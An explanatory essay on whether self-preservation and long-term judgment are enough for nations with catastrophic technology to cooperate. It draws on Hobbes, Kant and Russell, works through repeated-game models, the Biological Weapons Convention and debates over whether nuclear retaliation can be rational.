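# Are self-preservation and long-term judgment enough for stable cooperation among nations with catastrophic technology?

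## What does the argument claim, and who has made it?

Political philosophers have asked for centuries whether rival powers can keep the peace out of self-interest alone. Nuclear weapons made the question more urgent. The United States used the first atomic bombs in 1945, the Soviet Union tested one in 1949, and by 1953 both had tested devices that used fusion, the far more powerful process behind the hydrogen bomb. In 1958 the American Secretary of Defence, summarising a Pentagon report, expected a war between the two alliances to kill 160 million Americans, 200 million Russians and everyone in Western Europe and Britain, figures the British philosopher Bertrand Russell quoted in *Has Man a Future?* (1961). A government that started such a war would destroy its own country as well as the enemy's.

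Catastrophic technology is technology whose use or failure could destroy the nation that holds it as well as its rivals. Large nuclear arsenals are the clearest example, and some recent writers include superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The argument claims that nations with such technology will cooperate if each wants to survive and thinks ahead, even if they dislike each other and are not decent.

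### The steps of the argument

Laid out in order, the argument runs:

1. Several nations hold catastrophic technology, and each knows that the others hold it.
2. Each government ranks the survival of its own nation above its other goals (self-preservation).
3. Each government gives future consequences substantial weight and foresees them reasonably well (long-term judgment).
4. For a government like that, cooperating with its rivals is a better route to survival than attacking or cheating them, in a crisis as much as in calm times.
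5. So these governments cooperate stably, whether or not they feel compassion for their rivals or keep faith with their allies.

Most of the argument's difficulty is in step 4. That step has to follow from self-preservation and long-term judgment, given the weapons. If it were a separate assumption, those two would not be enough by themselves.

"Stable cooperation" here means a state of affairs in which no party gains by attacking or by breaking an agreement, and which survives crises and mistakes. It requires nations both to refrain from attacking each other and to make and keep agreements, and they may do the first without the second. The negotiations over a nuclear test ban, as Russell described them in 1961, are an example. Both sides agreed that the spread of nuclear weapons to new countries would make war more likely and that a test ban would slow the spread. Then the American government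 announced that it needed underground tests, which inspectors could easily miss. After the negotiators got past that, the Soviet government asked for three chief inspectors who could act only when unanimous. The talks stalled and Soviet testing resumed, though neither country attacked the other. A partial ban followed in 1963.

A nuclear attack puts the attacker's whole country at risk within hours. A concealed test or a few uncounted warheads put much less at risk and might bring an advantage. Fear of destruction therefore affects the decision to attack directly, but the decision to cheat on a treaty only indirectly. So an argument that self-preservation will keep nations at peace may be right, even if the same reasoning fails to show that they will keep their treaties.

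Calling the two assumptions sufficient is also a strong claim. It rules out every case in which governments meet both and still fight or break their agreements, so a single coherent case of that kind refutes it. Calling them helpful is much weaker, and means only that governments that meet them cooperate more often than those that don't. Calling them necessary means that no cooperation happens without them. What counts as evidence depends on which claim is made. A reckless dictator who starts a war doesn't refute sufficiency, because he never met the assumptions, though he matters a great deal to anyone who hopes to rely on the argument. Decades without a nuclear war don't establish sufficiency either, because luck or some unstated condition may have prevented one.

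### Hobbes: fear of death as a reason for peace, and for attack

Both assumptions appear in *Leviathan* (1651), by the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes. Hobbes imagined people living without a government and explained, without appealing to kindness, what would lead them to peace. In his account, fear of death, desire for the things that make life comfortable, and hope of getting those things by work incline people to peace. Reason then "suggesteth convenient articles of peace" on which they can agree.

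The same chapter contains a darker argument that starts from the same ideas. Hobbes's people are roughly equal, in the sense that the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or with the help of others. Hobbes concluded that this mutual vulnerability leads to conflict, whereas step 4 needs it to make everyone careful. Equal ability produces equal hope, so two people who want the same thing become enemies. Since neither can trust the other, the most reasonable protection is "anticipation", which means mastering the others before they can strike. This motive drives even people who want only safety. Hobbes called it diffidence, an old word for distrust, and counted it among the main causes of quarrel, along with competition and glory.

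Hobbes attached a condition to his rules of reason. Everyone should seek peace as long as there is hope of obtaining it, but may use every advantage of war when there is none. Everyone should also give up the right to do as he likes if others do the same, but a man who disarms alone makes himself prey. Hobbes thought promises helped little, because nothing is easier to break than a man's word, and people keep it out of fear of the consequences. In the next chapter, *Of Other Laws of Nature*, he held that agreements become valid only once a civil power can compel people to keep them, and he introduced a "fool" who sees no injustice in breaking a bargain when doing so benefits him. Hobbes's solution was a sovereign strong enough to keep everybody in awe.

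Nations have no such sovereign, as Hobbes knew. He described kings as standing in the posture of gladiators, with their weapons pointed and their eyes fixed on one another. He found this bearable because rulers who stand guard in this way protect their subjects' industry, which spares those subjects the misery of individuals living without law. But he was thinking of forts and guns. His reasoning no longer holds for a war that could kill most of the population on both sides, because standing guard would not protect anyone's industry.

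### Kant's devils live under law

The best-known version of the idea comes from the German philosopher Immanuel Kant. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795; modernised English version 2010), he argued that organising a state is possible "even for a race of devils, as long as they can think". He was replying to people who said a republic would need a nation of angels. Kant's devils all want general laws for their own preservation, but each would secretly like to exempt himself. The task is to find a constitution that sets their selfish intentions against one another, so that they behave in public as if they had no such intentions. Kant thought the problem must have a solution because it does not require anyone to become morally better.

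That is very close to the modern argument, which also relies on a wish for self-preservation and enough understanding, not on goodwill. But the devils put themselves under laws that a state enforces against any devil who cheats. In the same essay, Kant wrote that states are under no common external authority. Each judges its own case, and a peace treaty may end one war while governments can still always find new grounds for another. So although thinking devils can build a state, it does not follow that several such states will live in peace with one another.

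Kant changed his view of how states should secure peace. In 1784, according to Kleingeld's *Kant's Theory of Peace* (2006), he wanted states to leave their lawless condition as individuals do, by joining a federation with common laws and the power to enforce them. He argued that the plan was feasible by appealing to rulers' enlightened self-interest. By the 1790s he was proposing a voluntary league with no power to coerce its members, and he relied on wider forces as well as rulers' self-interest, including the peaceful tendency of republics.

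Kant still described a world republic as what reason requires. Many commentators see the league as a concession to what states will accept, which is inconsistent with his firm rejection of such concessions elsewhere. Kleingeld argues instead that the league is the only permissible way to move towards the federation, which remains the goal. A state, unlike individuals leaving the lawless condition, already has a legal order, so outsiders who forced it into a federation would override the citizens who made its laws. On either reading, Kant thought the league would hold back hostility while it lasted, but that hostility would always be in danger of breaking out again.

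Kant's remarks on republics also bear on step 2, because they raise the question of whose survival counts. He argued that citizens who decide on war will be very cautious, because they have to fight it, pay for it and repair the damage. A ruler who owns the state gives up nothing, not even his hunting or his banquets, so he can go to war for trivial reasons. Kant was writing about wars that a king could sit out, and a nuclear war might reach the king too. But a ruler's wish to stay alive, or to stay in power, still differs from a government's concern for its nation. Kant also thought that selfish inclinations push nations towards peace reliably enough to make working for peace a duty, but not reliably enough to let anyone predict peace.

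### Russell's appeal to common sense

Russell put the argument directly to the nuclear powers. In *Common Sense and Nuclear Warfare* (1959), he looked for ways to peace that communist nations, NATO nations and uncommitted nations could equally accept. He had strong opinions about the two political systems but declared those opinions irrelevant to the danger. He appealed only to common sense, and to everyone who hoped for human survival. He argued that neither side had to change its aims and that governments had only to recognise certain facts about how to achieve them. He had made much the same offer to the American president and the Soviet leader in his *Open Letter to Eisenhower and Krushchev* (1957), published in the New Statesman. Each side could keep its creed if it stopped trying to spread it by force of arms. In 1961 Russell went further and called nuclear war a folly "even from the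 narrowest point of view of self-interest". He thought the only motive that might persuade negotiators was an awareness on both sides of the futile horror of such a war.

Russell appealed to the survival of humanity, but a government that puts its own nation first need not care about humanity as a whole. Concern for the nation and concern for humanity recommend the same policy only if no nation can expect to come through a war intact. That is why Russell put so much effort into arguing that nobody could win, and why he objected so strongly when John Foster Dulles, then American Secretary of State, said that the United States might win a hot war.

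Russell also worried about what happens when only one side is reasonable, most clearly in a radio talk given five years before the 1959 book. In his notes for the broadcast, Russell (1954), in *Man's Peril*, wrote that the reasonable side then comes off worse. In the talk, he argued that a government that announced it would not go to war under any circumstances would be at the other's mercy in every dispute, so each must keep insisting, for self-preservation, that there are provocations it will not endure. He compared the two powers to duellists who may both fear death and want a settlement, but cannot say so without looking like cowards. His remedy was for neutral countries to propose terms that both powers could accept simultaneously. The comparison raises a difficulty for step 4, because the duellists satisfy both assumptions and are still about to fight.

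Russell also did not believe that shared interest would hold permanently. By 1961 he thought it practically certain that a civilisation capable of modern science would not last unless a single world authority held all the major weapons, since law is "a farce unless there is power to enforce it". He wanted nations to negotiate out of common interest and then be held to their agreements by force. Like Hobbes, and Kant in 1784, he began from self-interest and then called for an enforcer, so none of the three supports the view that self-preservation and long-term judgment are enough.

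Between 1945 and 1948, when only the United States had atomic bombs, Russell repeatedly proposed threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control. The American philosopher Lackey (1984), in *Russell's contribution to the study of nuclear weapons policy*, reconstructs his reasoning: a two-sided atomic war was likely once the Soviet Union had the bomb, and a one-sided war before then would be far smaller and therefore better. Lackey points out that Russell had his facts wrong, since the American stockpile held only nine bombs in 1946 and no more than fifty in 1948. But Russell looked decades ahead and cared about survival, and he still arrived at an ultimatum. He changed his advice because the Soviet Union acquired atomic weapons, so step 1, in which several nations hold the technology, is a substantive part of the argument.

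Lackey also makes a more general criticism. Russell kept appealing to the mutual interest of East and West, but a mutual interest is just a sum of self-interests that happen to converge, and self-interests may diverge. Russell himself had compared the Cold War to Chicken, the game in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. If I can see that you are sensible enough to swerve, I do best by holding firm. Each driver can then exploit the other's good sense, even though both dread the crash.

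### Two games and three terms

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, makes the point about convergence precise. In the two games most relevant here, nations A and B each choose to cooperate (keep a treaty, hold fire) or defect (cheat, attack) without seeing the other's choice first. Each table cell gives A's payoff and then B's, and higher numbers are better.

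In the prisoner's dilemma each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four payoffs have standard letters. T = 5 is the temptation to defect against a cooperator, R = 3 is the reward for mutual cooperation, P = 1 is the punishment for mutual defection, and S = 0 is the "sucker's payoff" for cooperating alone. A gets more by defecting whether B cooperates (5 instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0). The same is true for B, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

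An equilibrium is a pair of choices where neither side can gain by changing only its own. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium in this table. More intelligent players would reach the same outcome, because defecting is not a mistake in reasoning.

Repeated dealings between nations might make cooperation stable, because a government that cheats today may suffer for it later. How much that matters to the government depends on its discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the next period counts compared with this one. With a discount factor of 0.9, a payoff of 3 next year is worth 2.7 today, and a payoff of 3 ten years away is worth about 1.05. A payoff of 3 every year forever, starting now, is worth 3 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 30. With a discount factor of 0.5, the same stream is worth only 6. People who write about cooperation call a high discount factor a long "shadow of the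 future." The discount factor covers only one half of long-term judgment, the weight a government gives to later consequences, and not how correctly it foresees them.

Swapping the 5 and the 3 in the first table gives the assurance game, also called the stag hunt or trust dilemma. Mutual cooperation now has the highest payoff.

| Assurance game | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
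| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each side wants to cooperate if, and only if, it expects the other to. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, since a nation that defects from the first drops from 5 to 3, and a nation that cooperates alone instead of joining the second drops from 1 to 0. Which of the two they reach depends on what they believe about each other. If A thinks that B will cooperate with probability *p*, cooperating is worth 5*p* to A and defecting is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), so A cooperates when *p* is above one third. That threshold is fairly low, but it is higher the worse the outcome of misplaced trust. If the 0 were −20, A would need to be more than 91 per cent sure of B. Hobbes's rule about giving up one's rights only if others do so too fits this game well, and so do Russell's duellists.

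The remaining term is secure retaliation, the ability to strike back with devastating force after absorbing a surprise attack. It is the nearest thing nations have to the enforcer whom Hobbes, Kant and Russell wanted. If the victim's missiles survive, and the attacker expects it to launch them, the payoff for attacking a peaceful rival drops from 5 to far below the reward for cooperating. Mutual restraint then becomes an equilibrium even if the game is played only once. Lackey considers the absence of this idea the greatest weakness of Russell's 1959 book. The first nuclear-armed submarines, which are very hard to destroy in a surprise attack, were under construction that year, and by the late 1960s both superpowers could retaliate securely. Later defenders of nuclear caution, above all the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz, built on that fact. Secure retaliation does less for treaties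 than for peace, because no government will launch its missiles over a hidden test, so the payoff for small-scale cheating stays about where it was.

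## Under what conditions do the two assumptions produce cooperation?

The best formal support for the argument comes from repeated dealings, in which a nation can respond to a rival's cheating by ending its own cooperation, without needing a world government to step in.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Suppose that nations A and B play the prisoner's dilemma every year, with the same payoffs as before (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0) and no known final year. Each follows a strategy called grim trigger, in which it cooperates until the other side defects, then defects for ever. The discount factor is δ.

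If A keeps cooperating, it gets R every year, which is worth R ÷ (1 − δ). If A cheats, it gets T this year and P in every later year, which is worth T + δP ÷ (1 − δ). So A does at least as well by cooperating when

R ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ T + δP ÷ (1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R) ÷ (T − P) = (5 − 3) ÷ (5 − 1) = 0.5.

At a discount factor of 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 to A and cheating only 14. At 0.3, cooperating is worth about 4.3 and cheating about 5.4, so A cheats.

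This test is easy to pass. A discount factor of one half is equivalent to an interest rate of 100 per cent per period, and if a period is a year, few governments with long-term judgment discount the future that steeply. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003) gets the same figure of one half for two firms that keep prices high without an explicit agreement, each knowing that undercutting the other would start a price war. B's threat to punish A for defecting is also easy to carry out, because once B expects A to defect, defecting is in B's own interest. Nuclear retaliation is different, because it may bring the victim no benefit.

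This cooperation depends on the game having no known final year. If both sides knew that the game ended in year ten, neither could punish cheating in that year, so both would cheat. Knowing this, they would have no reason to cooperate in year nine either, and so on back to the start. Oye argues in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* that this problem has limited importance in international relations because governments generally don't know when the last round will come.

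Repetition also turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. If each nation has to choose at the start between grim trigger and permanent defection, the totals at a discount factor of 0.9 are:

| | B plays grim trigger | B always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A plays grim trigger** | 30, 30 | 9, 14 |
| **A always defects** | 14, 9 | 10, 10 |

A now wants to cooperate if B will, and it needs to see only a 6 per cent chance that B is playing grim trigger, since one year of being cheated is a small loss compared with the gains from decades of cooperation. At a discount factor of 0.6 A needs to put that chance at 50 per cent, and at 0.5 it needs to be certain. Patience therefore makes cooperation possible and reduces the trust it requires.

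Grim trigger would be a bad rule for real governments, because one mistake or false report would end cooperation permanently. Tit for tat is more forgiving. Under this rule, a government cooperates first, then copies whatever the other side did last. With these payoffs, it deters cheating only if the discount factor is at least two thirds, because a government that cheats can restore cooperation by accepting one bad year.

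Cooperation is harder when nobody can tell cheating from bad luck. Ivaldi and colleagues describe a case where each firm sees only its own sales, which may collapse because a rival undercut it or because customers disappeared. If the firms forgave every collapse, each could cheat and blame the market. They therefore have to start a price war after every collapse, whatever its cause, and keep it going long enough to deter cheating. If demand collapses 30 per cent of the time, the discount factor required for cooperation rises from 0.5 to 0.71. At 50 per cent or more, no discount factor is high enough. Patient firms can still cooperate much of the time, but they will sometimes punish each other when nobody has cheated. Nations in the same position might rearm over a false alarm, so a mistake could disrupt their cooperation.

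### Why the folk theorem doesn't predict cooperation

Grim trigger is one example of how patient players can sustain a great many outcomes in a repeated game. Game theorists knew this general result by the 1950s, and they call it the folk theorem because it circulated before anyone published it. *A Folk Theorem for Discounted Repeated Games*, by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, presents a simple version. Given any equilibrium of the single game, players who are patient enough can sustain forever any other combination of choices that they all prefer to it, because each expects a permanent return to the equilibrium if anyone deviates. More general versions cover almost any average payoff that gives each player more than it could guarantee itself against hostile opponents.

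The theorem shows that cooperation is one of many possible equilibria among patient players, so it doesn't guarantee that they will cooperate. Permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium, at every discount factor. If B will defect whatever A does, A's best reply is to defect every year, however much A cares about the distant future.

Unequal arrangements can also be stable. Suppose B cheats openly every third year, A tolerates it, and both would switch to permanent defection if either departed from this pattern. At a discount factor of 0.9, even in a year when B is about to cheat, A expects a payoff of about 18.9 from continuing the arrangement and only 10 from defecting. A therefore continues, and B can exploit it partly because A is patient.

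The economist Jean Tirole called this abundance of equilibria "an embarrassment of riches". *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016), which quotes him, pools laboratory data from 15 papers, in which 2,415 people made 157,170 choices in prisoner's dilemmas. In the repeated games, the experimenters fixed the probability of another round, which served as the discount factor.

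At first, the chance of another round made little difference to whether people cooperated. For one set of payoffs, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that 49 per cent of people would cooperate in the opening round of their first game if the chance of another round was about one in ten, and 62 per cent if it was about nine in ten. By the fifteenth game, the estimates were 20 and 81 per cent. People evidently had to learn from experience how much repetition mattered. Even then, most people didn't always cooperate when cooperation was an equilibrium. Cooperation rates were high only where cooperating was a good bet even for someone with considerable doubt about what the other player would do.

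The theory is better at predicting where cooperation will fail than where it will succeed. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette found that when the payoffs and the chance of another round ruled out a cooperative equilibrium, cooperation fell to low levels as people gained experience. The participants played for modest sums and could start again many times, but nuclear powers have no such practice games.

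### Cheating that goes unnoticed

So far the cheat has enjoyed only one good year before the other side reacts. Suppose instead that the cheating goes unnoticed for *k* years. The cheat collects T in each of those years and P in every year afterwards, which is worth

[T(1 − δᵏ) + δᵏP] ÷ (1 − δ).

Cooperation is worth R ÷ (1 − δ), as before, so it is at least as good when

δᵏ ≥ (T − R) ÷ (T − P).

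The right-hand side hasn't changed. But now the discount factor multiplied by itself *k* times has to reach it, and that is much harder. With the standard payoffs:

| Years before the other side reacts | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.93 |
| 20 | 0.97 |

A government with an annual discount factor of 0.9 keeps the agreement if its rival would discover a violation within six years, and breaks it if discovery would take seven. If the rival would never discover the violation, δᵏ shrinks to zero and no discount factor below 1 is enough to sustain cooperation. Ivaldi and colleagues derive the same condition for firms that fix their prices for several periods and so can't respond at once when a rival undercuts them.

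Harsher punishment can make up for some of the delay. If P were −10 instead of 1, cooperation with a ten-year delay would require a discount factor of only 0.82. But governments can't make punishments as harsh as they like. Ciarreta and Gutiérrez-Hita's *Collusion sustainability with optimal punishments and detection lags* models firms that use the most effective punishments available, and finds that even these fail to restore cooperation as the delay grows.

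Faster reactions help players cooperate. Friedman and colleagues devised a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which players could change strategy at any moment. *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (2026) recounts that these players cooperated more when they could retaliate sooner.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of germs and toxins as weapons, but has no inspection system. A government that suspected a breach could ask for consultations or complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States had already renounced biological weapons in 1969.

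The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected a weapons accident, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat and outsiders couldn't inspect the site. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the Biopreparat institutes, defected in 1989. Russian president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

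Fourteen years passed between the convention's entry into force and Pasechnik's defection. With the standard payoffs, a government would need an annual discount factor above 0.95 to keep an agreement if cheating took that long to expose. Soviet planners had little reason to expect exposure even that soon.

More patience might not have helped, because the formula assumes that the victim responds to cheating by defecting too. The United States had given up biological weapons partly because it saw little military use for them, and it didn't resume making them after Sverdlovsk. If the victim won't respond in a way that hurts the cheater, the cheater keeps collecting T even after discovery and has no reason to stop, whatever its discount factor.

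The Soviet programme may not have been only exploitation, either. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he had believed in a secret American programme until he toured the old American sites in 1991. The United States had stopped making the weapons, but without inspections a suspicious rival had no good way of knowing that. On Alibek's account, the game looks more like an assurance game than a prisoner's dilemma, with one side wrongly expecting the other to defect. A stronger wish to survive would have worsened this distrust, which Hobbes called diffidence.

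The first Strategic Arms Limitation agreement, also from 1972, limited missile launchers, which satellites could photograph and count, and the Soviet Union broadly stayed within those limits. The same leaders, with the same interest in survival, treated this agreement and the germ weapons treaty very differently. Missiles and germs differ in other ways, so the comparison can't prove that detection made the difference.

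### What Axelrod and Keohane add

*Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy*, a 1985 essay in *World Politics* by Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane, lists four things that make the shadow of the future effective when states must cooperate without a world government. Only the first, long time horizons, is a matter of patience. The other three are regular stakes, reliable information about what others are doing, and quick feedback when others change course.

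Regular stakes matter because governments have to resist temptation even in the year when it is strongest. Suppose a sudden opportunity raises T from 5 to 9 for one year. A now gains 6 by cheating instead of 2, and still loses 2 in each later year, so the discount factor it needs rises from 0.5 to 0.75. If T rose to 25, it would need 0.92. Ivaldi and colleagues find the same pattern among firms in a boom, when undercutting a rival pays most. They also argue that innovation makes cooperation harder, because a breakthrough may put one firm so far ahead that its rivals can hardly punish it. A military breakthrough could give a nation the same advantage.

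Cooperation also becomes harder as the number of nations grows. Axelrod and Keohane point out that in a large group it is hard to identify a cheater, to punish only that cheater, and to persuade anyone to take on the burden of punishment. Even institutions with no power to enforce an agreement can help by providing information and setting standards by which states can judge each other's conduct.

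Oye, who wrote the introduction to the same collection, adds that governments need to control their own organisations. Arms suppliers and defence planners tend to resist cancelling a weapon even when a rival has cancelled one, so a leader who wants to play tit for tat may be unable to. He also warns that repetition can make Chicken, Russell's image of the Cold War, more dangerous, because a driver who refuses to swerve may gain a reputation that makes the other driver swerve next time.

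Axelrod, Keohane and Oye all saw a problem in applying these results to war. Axelrod and Keohane observed that in economic relations one side can rarely eliminate the other or change the game decisively with one move, whereas a successful surprise attack might do so. Oye wrote that when attackers have the advantage, a state considering a surprise attack is in something close to a single-play game, because the attack changes the options and payoffs in every later round.

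### A defection that ends the game

In the repeated game, the prospect of bad later rounds deters cheating. After a nuclear strike, there may be no later rounds in which to punish the cheater. Mathematicians call this an absorbing game, which *Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (2018) defines as a game where each round has some probability, depending on the players' moves, of fixing the payoff for all later rounds.

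Suppose that coexistence gives A a payoff of R every year for ever. If A strikes, it succeeds with probability *q*, meaning that it destroys its rival's ability to retaliate, and then it gets W every year for ever. If the strike fails, retaliation costs A an amount D every year for ever. The two options are worth:

- coexistence: R ÷ (1 − δ)
- strike: [*q*W − (1 − *q*)D] ÷ (1 − δ)

Both are divided by (1 − δ), so the discount factor cancels out. Striking pays when *q*W − (1 − *q*)D is greater than R, which means when

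*q* > (R + D) ÷ (W + D).

With R = 3 and W = 5, the chance of success that a government needs before a strike pays is:

| Yearly cost of a failed strike (D) | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 0.98 |

Patience does not affect the decision here, since a government with a discount factor of 0.99 makes the same choice as one with a discount factor of 0.1. Foresight, the other half of long-term judgment, still matters because a government acts on its own estimates of *q* and D. A government that badly overestimates its chance of a clean first strike may attack when the real chance is 20 per cent.

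Fear of destruction makes a government require a higher chance of success before it strikes, and a rival's secure retaliatory force lowers its actual chance. Fear alone isn't enough, because however large D is, the threshold stays below 1 as long as W is greater than R, so a government that was certain of success would strike. Suppose that the rival keeps ten missile submarines at sea, that one survivor is enough for devastating retaliation, and that A has an independent 90 per cent chance of sinking each. A's chance of sinking all ten is only about 35 per cent. If better sensors raised the chance for each submarine to 99 per cent, the chance of sinking all ten would be about 90 per cent, and with D = 10 A would do better to strike, even though neither government's wish to survive had changed.

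The argument is strongest if even a successful strike would ruin the attacker, for example through fallout or climate damage. Then W is less than R, and no chance of success is high enough to justify a strike. Russell was trying to show something like this when he argued that nobody could win a nuclear war.

Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, set out the decision in similar terms, comparing the expected value of two options, Strike and Wait, for each superpower. He used no discount factor. For a government to wait, it has to value continued peace above the result of striking first, and he warned that this "does not follow automatically from the existence on both sides of nuclear weapons". He cited the strategist Albert Wohlstetter, who had pointed out in 1959 that American forces might be very exposed to a surprise attack. Retaliation by the surviving forces might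 then do less damage than the Russians had suffered in the past.

Ellsberg also cared about how much better waiting was than striking. If the gap is small, a lost limited war, an uprising at home or the loss of allies might close it, because each makes peace less attractive. In the strike formula, for example, if a crisis lowers R from 3 to 1, the chance of success needed for a strike falls from 0.60 to 0.20 when D is 0, but only from 0.87 to 0.73 when D is 10. He thought a wide gap would also lead governments to take more care over accidents, false alarms and unauthorised actions.

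The discount factor cancels because the gains and losses both start immediately and never change. If a war caused a large one-time loss but brought lasting gains, a patient government would find it more attractive than an impatient one would. The formula also assumes that the rival would retaliate and would never strike first. Ellsberg included the chance of an enemy attack in his calculation and showed that, if that chance is high enough, a government that prefers peace to every other outcome may still prefer striking to waiting.

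### The extra conditions

Self-preservation helps to explain why retaliation would be so bad for an attacker. Most of these models' other requirements concern weapons, information and expectations. A government can want to survive and value the future highly even when the conditions below don't hold.

For nations to keep their agreements:

- They expect to go on dealing with each other, with no known last round.
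- No single year offers a temptation far larger than usual.
- Each can detect cheating fairly soon and tell it apart from an accident.
- The injured side is able and willing to respond in a way that costs the cheat more than it gained.
- Each trusts the other enough to cooperate in the first place, since mutual defection is also an equilibrium.

For nations to refrain from attacking:

- Enough of each side's weapons would survive a surprise attack, and the attacker expects the victim to use them.
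- The likely destruction outweighs the likely gains from victory, by enough to allow for a crisis in which peace looks less attractive.
- Neither side puts a high probability on the other striking first.

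## Would a rational nation carry out the retaliation that keeps the peace?

A nation with secure retaliation can strike back after a surprise attack. This deters an attacker only if the attacker expects the survivors to do so, which is an assumption behind the calculations so far. But a government that cares only about its nation's survival may have no reason to strike back. By the time it has to decide, its cities are in ruins. Firing the remaining missiles won't bring anyone back and may provoke another attack.

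### Solving the game from the end

Suppose nation A either waits or attacks. If A attacks, nation B either retaliates or holds back. B wants as many of its people as possible to survive and has no interest in revenge.

| What happens | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 3 | 3 |
| A attacks, B holds back | 5 | −100 |
| A attacks, B retaliates | −100 | −101 |

Game theorists solve a game like this by starting with the last decision. After an attack, B gets −100 if it holds back and −101 if it retaliates, so it holds back. A can predict this, so it attacks, expecting 5 instead of the 3 it would get from waiting. Deterrence fails even though B's weapons survive and neither side makes a mistake.

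B could announce beforehand that it would retaliate. If A believed this, A would wait. These plans form an equilibrium, but only because B never has to act on its threat. A stricter standard, subgame perfect equilibrium, requires each side's plan to be in its interest at every point the game could reach, including points nobody expects it to reach. B's threat fails this test because retaliating would not be in B's interest if A did not wait.

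Patience doesn't help B. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, punishing a cheat was in the victim's own interest, but B has little future left to protect. Foresight makes things worse because A can see that B will hold back. In *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, Kroon gives two reasons why rational agents might be unable even to intend to retaliate: they may care above all about survival, and they may be unable to have senseless revenge as a goal.

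However, the result depends on a very small difference in B's payoffs. If B took enough satisfaction in revenge to raise its payoff for retaliating from −101 to −99, it would retaliate, and A would wait. A doesn't need to be sure that B would retaliate. If A thinks B will retaliate with probability *r*, attacking is worth 5 − 105*r*, which is less than the 3 A gets from waiting once *r* is above about 2 per cent.

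A limited attack makes the problem harder for B. Suppose A destroys B's missile bases, spares its cities, and threatens to destroy the cities if B fires back. Holding back might now be worth −20 to B and retaliating −100. A slight taste for revenge would no longer be enough to make B retaliate, because B still has its cities to lose.

### Can a nation intend to do what it will have no reason to do?

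B's difficulty would disappear if it could simply decide to retaliate and mean it. Philosophers have argued about whether a rational agent can do that.

*Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (Kavka 1978) describes a nation that can prevent an attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate, because leaks or spies would expose a bluff. Retaliating would be wrong, since it would kill millions of innocent people and might produce enough fallout to destroy humanity. Kavka concluded that it could be right to form an intention that would be wrong to carry out. But a rational and good leader couldn't form it, because nobody can rationally intend to do what he knows he will have conclusive reasons not to do. Such a leader might be right to corrupt himself, perhaps through re-education, until he was vengeful enough to mean the threat.

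Kavka was writing about morality, but self-interest raises the same problem, as his later "toxin puzzle" shows with an example that doesn't involve weapons. A donor will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin will make you ill for a day, and the payment depends only on the intention. By the afternoon you will have no reason to drink, and you know that at midnight, so it's hard to see how you could form the intention.

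In 1984 the philosopher David Gauthier argued that a rational agent could both form such an intention and act on it. MacIntosh (1991) reconstructs his reasoning in *Retaliation Rationalized*. Intending to retaliate serves the agent's aims better than not intending to, so it is rational to form the intention. If it is rational to form an intention, it is also rational to carry it out, even when doing so makes things worse. In the game above, if a sincere threat deters A 99 times in 100, B gets about 2 on average, including the one time it has to retaliate. Without the threat, B gets −100.

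David Lewis argued in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World* (1984) that forming an intention to retaliate and later retaliating are different acts, so one can be rational and the other irrational. Levy, in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, likewise denies that drinking the toxin is rational just because intending to drink it is. MacIntosh reports that Mark Vorobej attacked Gauthier's argument on its own terms. A retaliatory disposition is best before an attack but a peaceful one is best afterward, so an agent who acts on the best available disposition won't retaliate. Gauthier could answer that the agent allowed for the possibility that deterrence would fail when it chose its disposition. MacIntosh replies that deterrence was still possible then but isn't after an attack.

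MacIntosh nevertheless thinks that retaliation can be rational, because an agent may have good reason to change what it wants. If preferring retaliation is the best way to avoid being attacked, a rational nation should come to prefer it. But a nation that changed its preference to protect itself would no longer rank its survival above everything else when deciding whether to retaliate.

Gauthier later withdrew his defence of nuclear deterrence. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he proposed that it is rational to carry out a commitment only if doing so leaves you better off than if you had never made it. Suppose two farmers agree to help each other with the harvest. The one who receives help first is still better off after returning it than if he had harvested alone, so he has reason to keep his word. A threat usually fails this test, because someone who has to carry it out has already lost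 what the threat was meant to protect. A general policy of threats can pass, as when a firm always punishes price-cutting and gains overall. But no policy could bring enough benefits to outweigh total disaster, so Gauthier concluded that "a rational agent cannot sincerely and wittingly issue an apocalyptic threat". He still thought that a rational person would drink the toxin in Kavka's puzzle.

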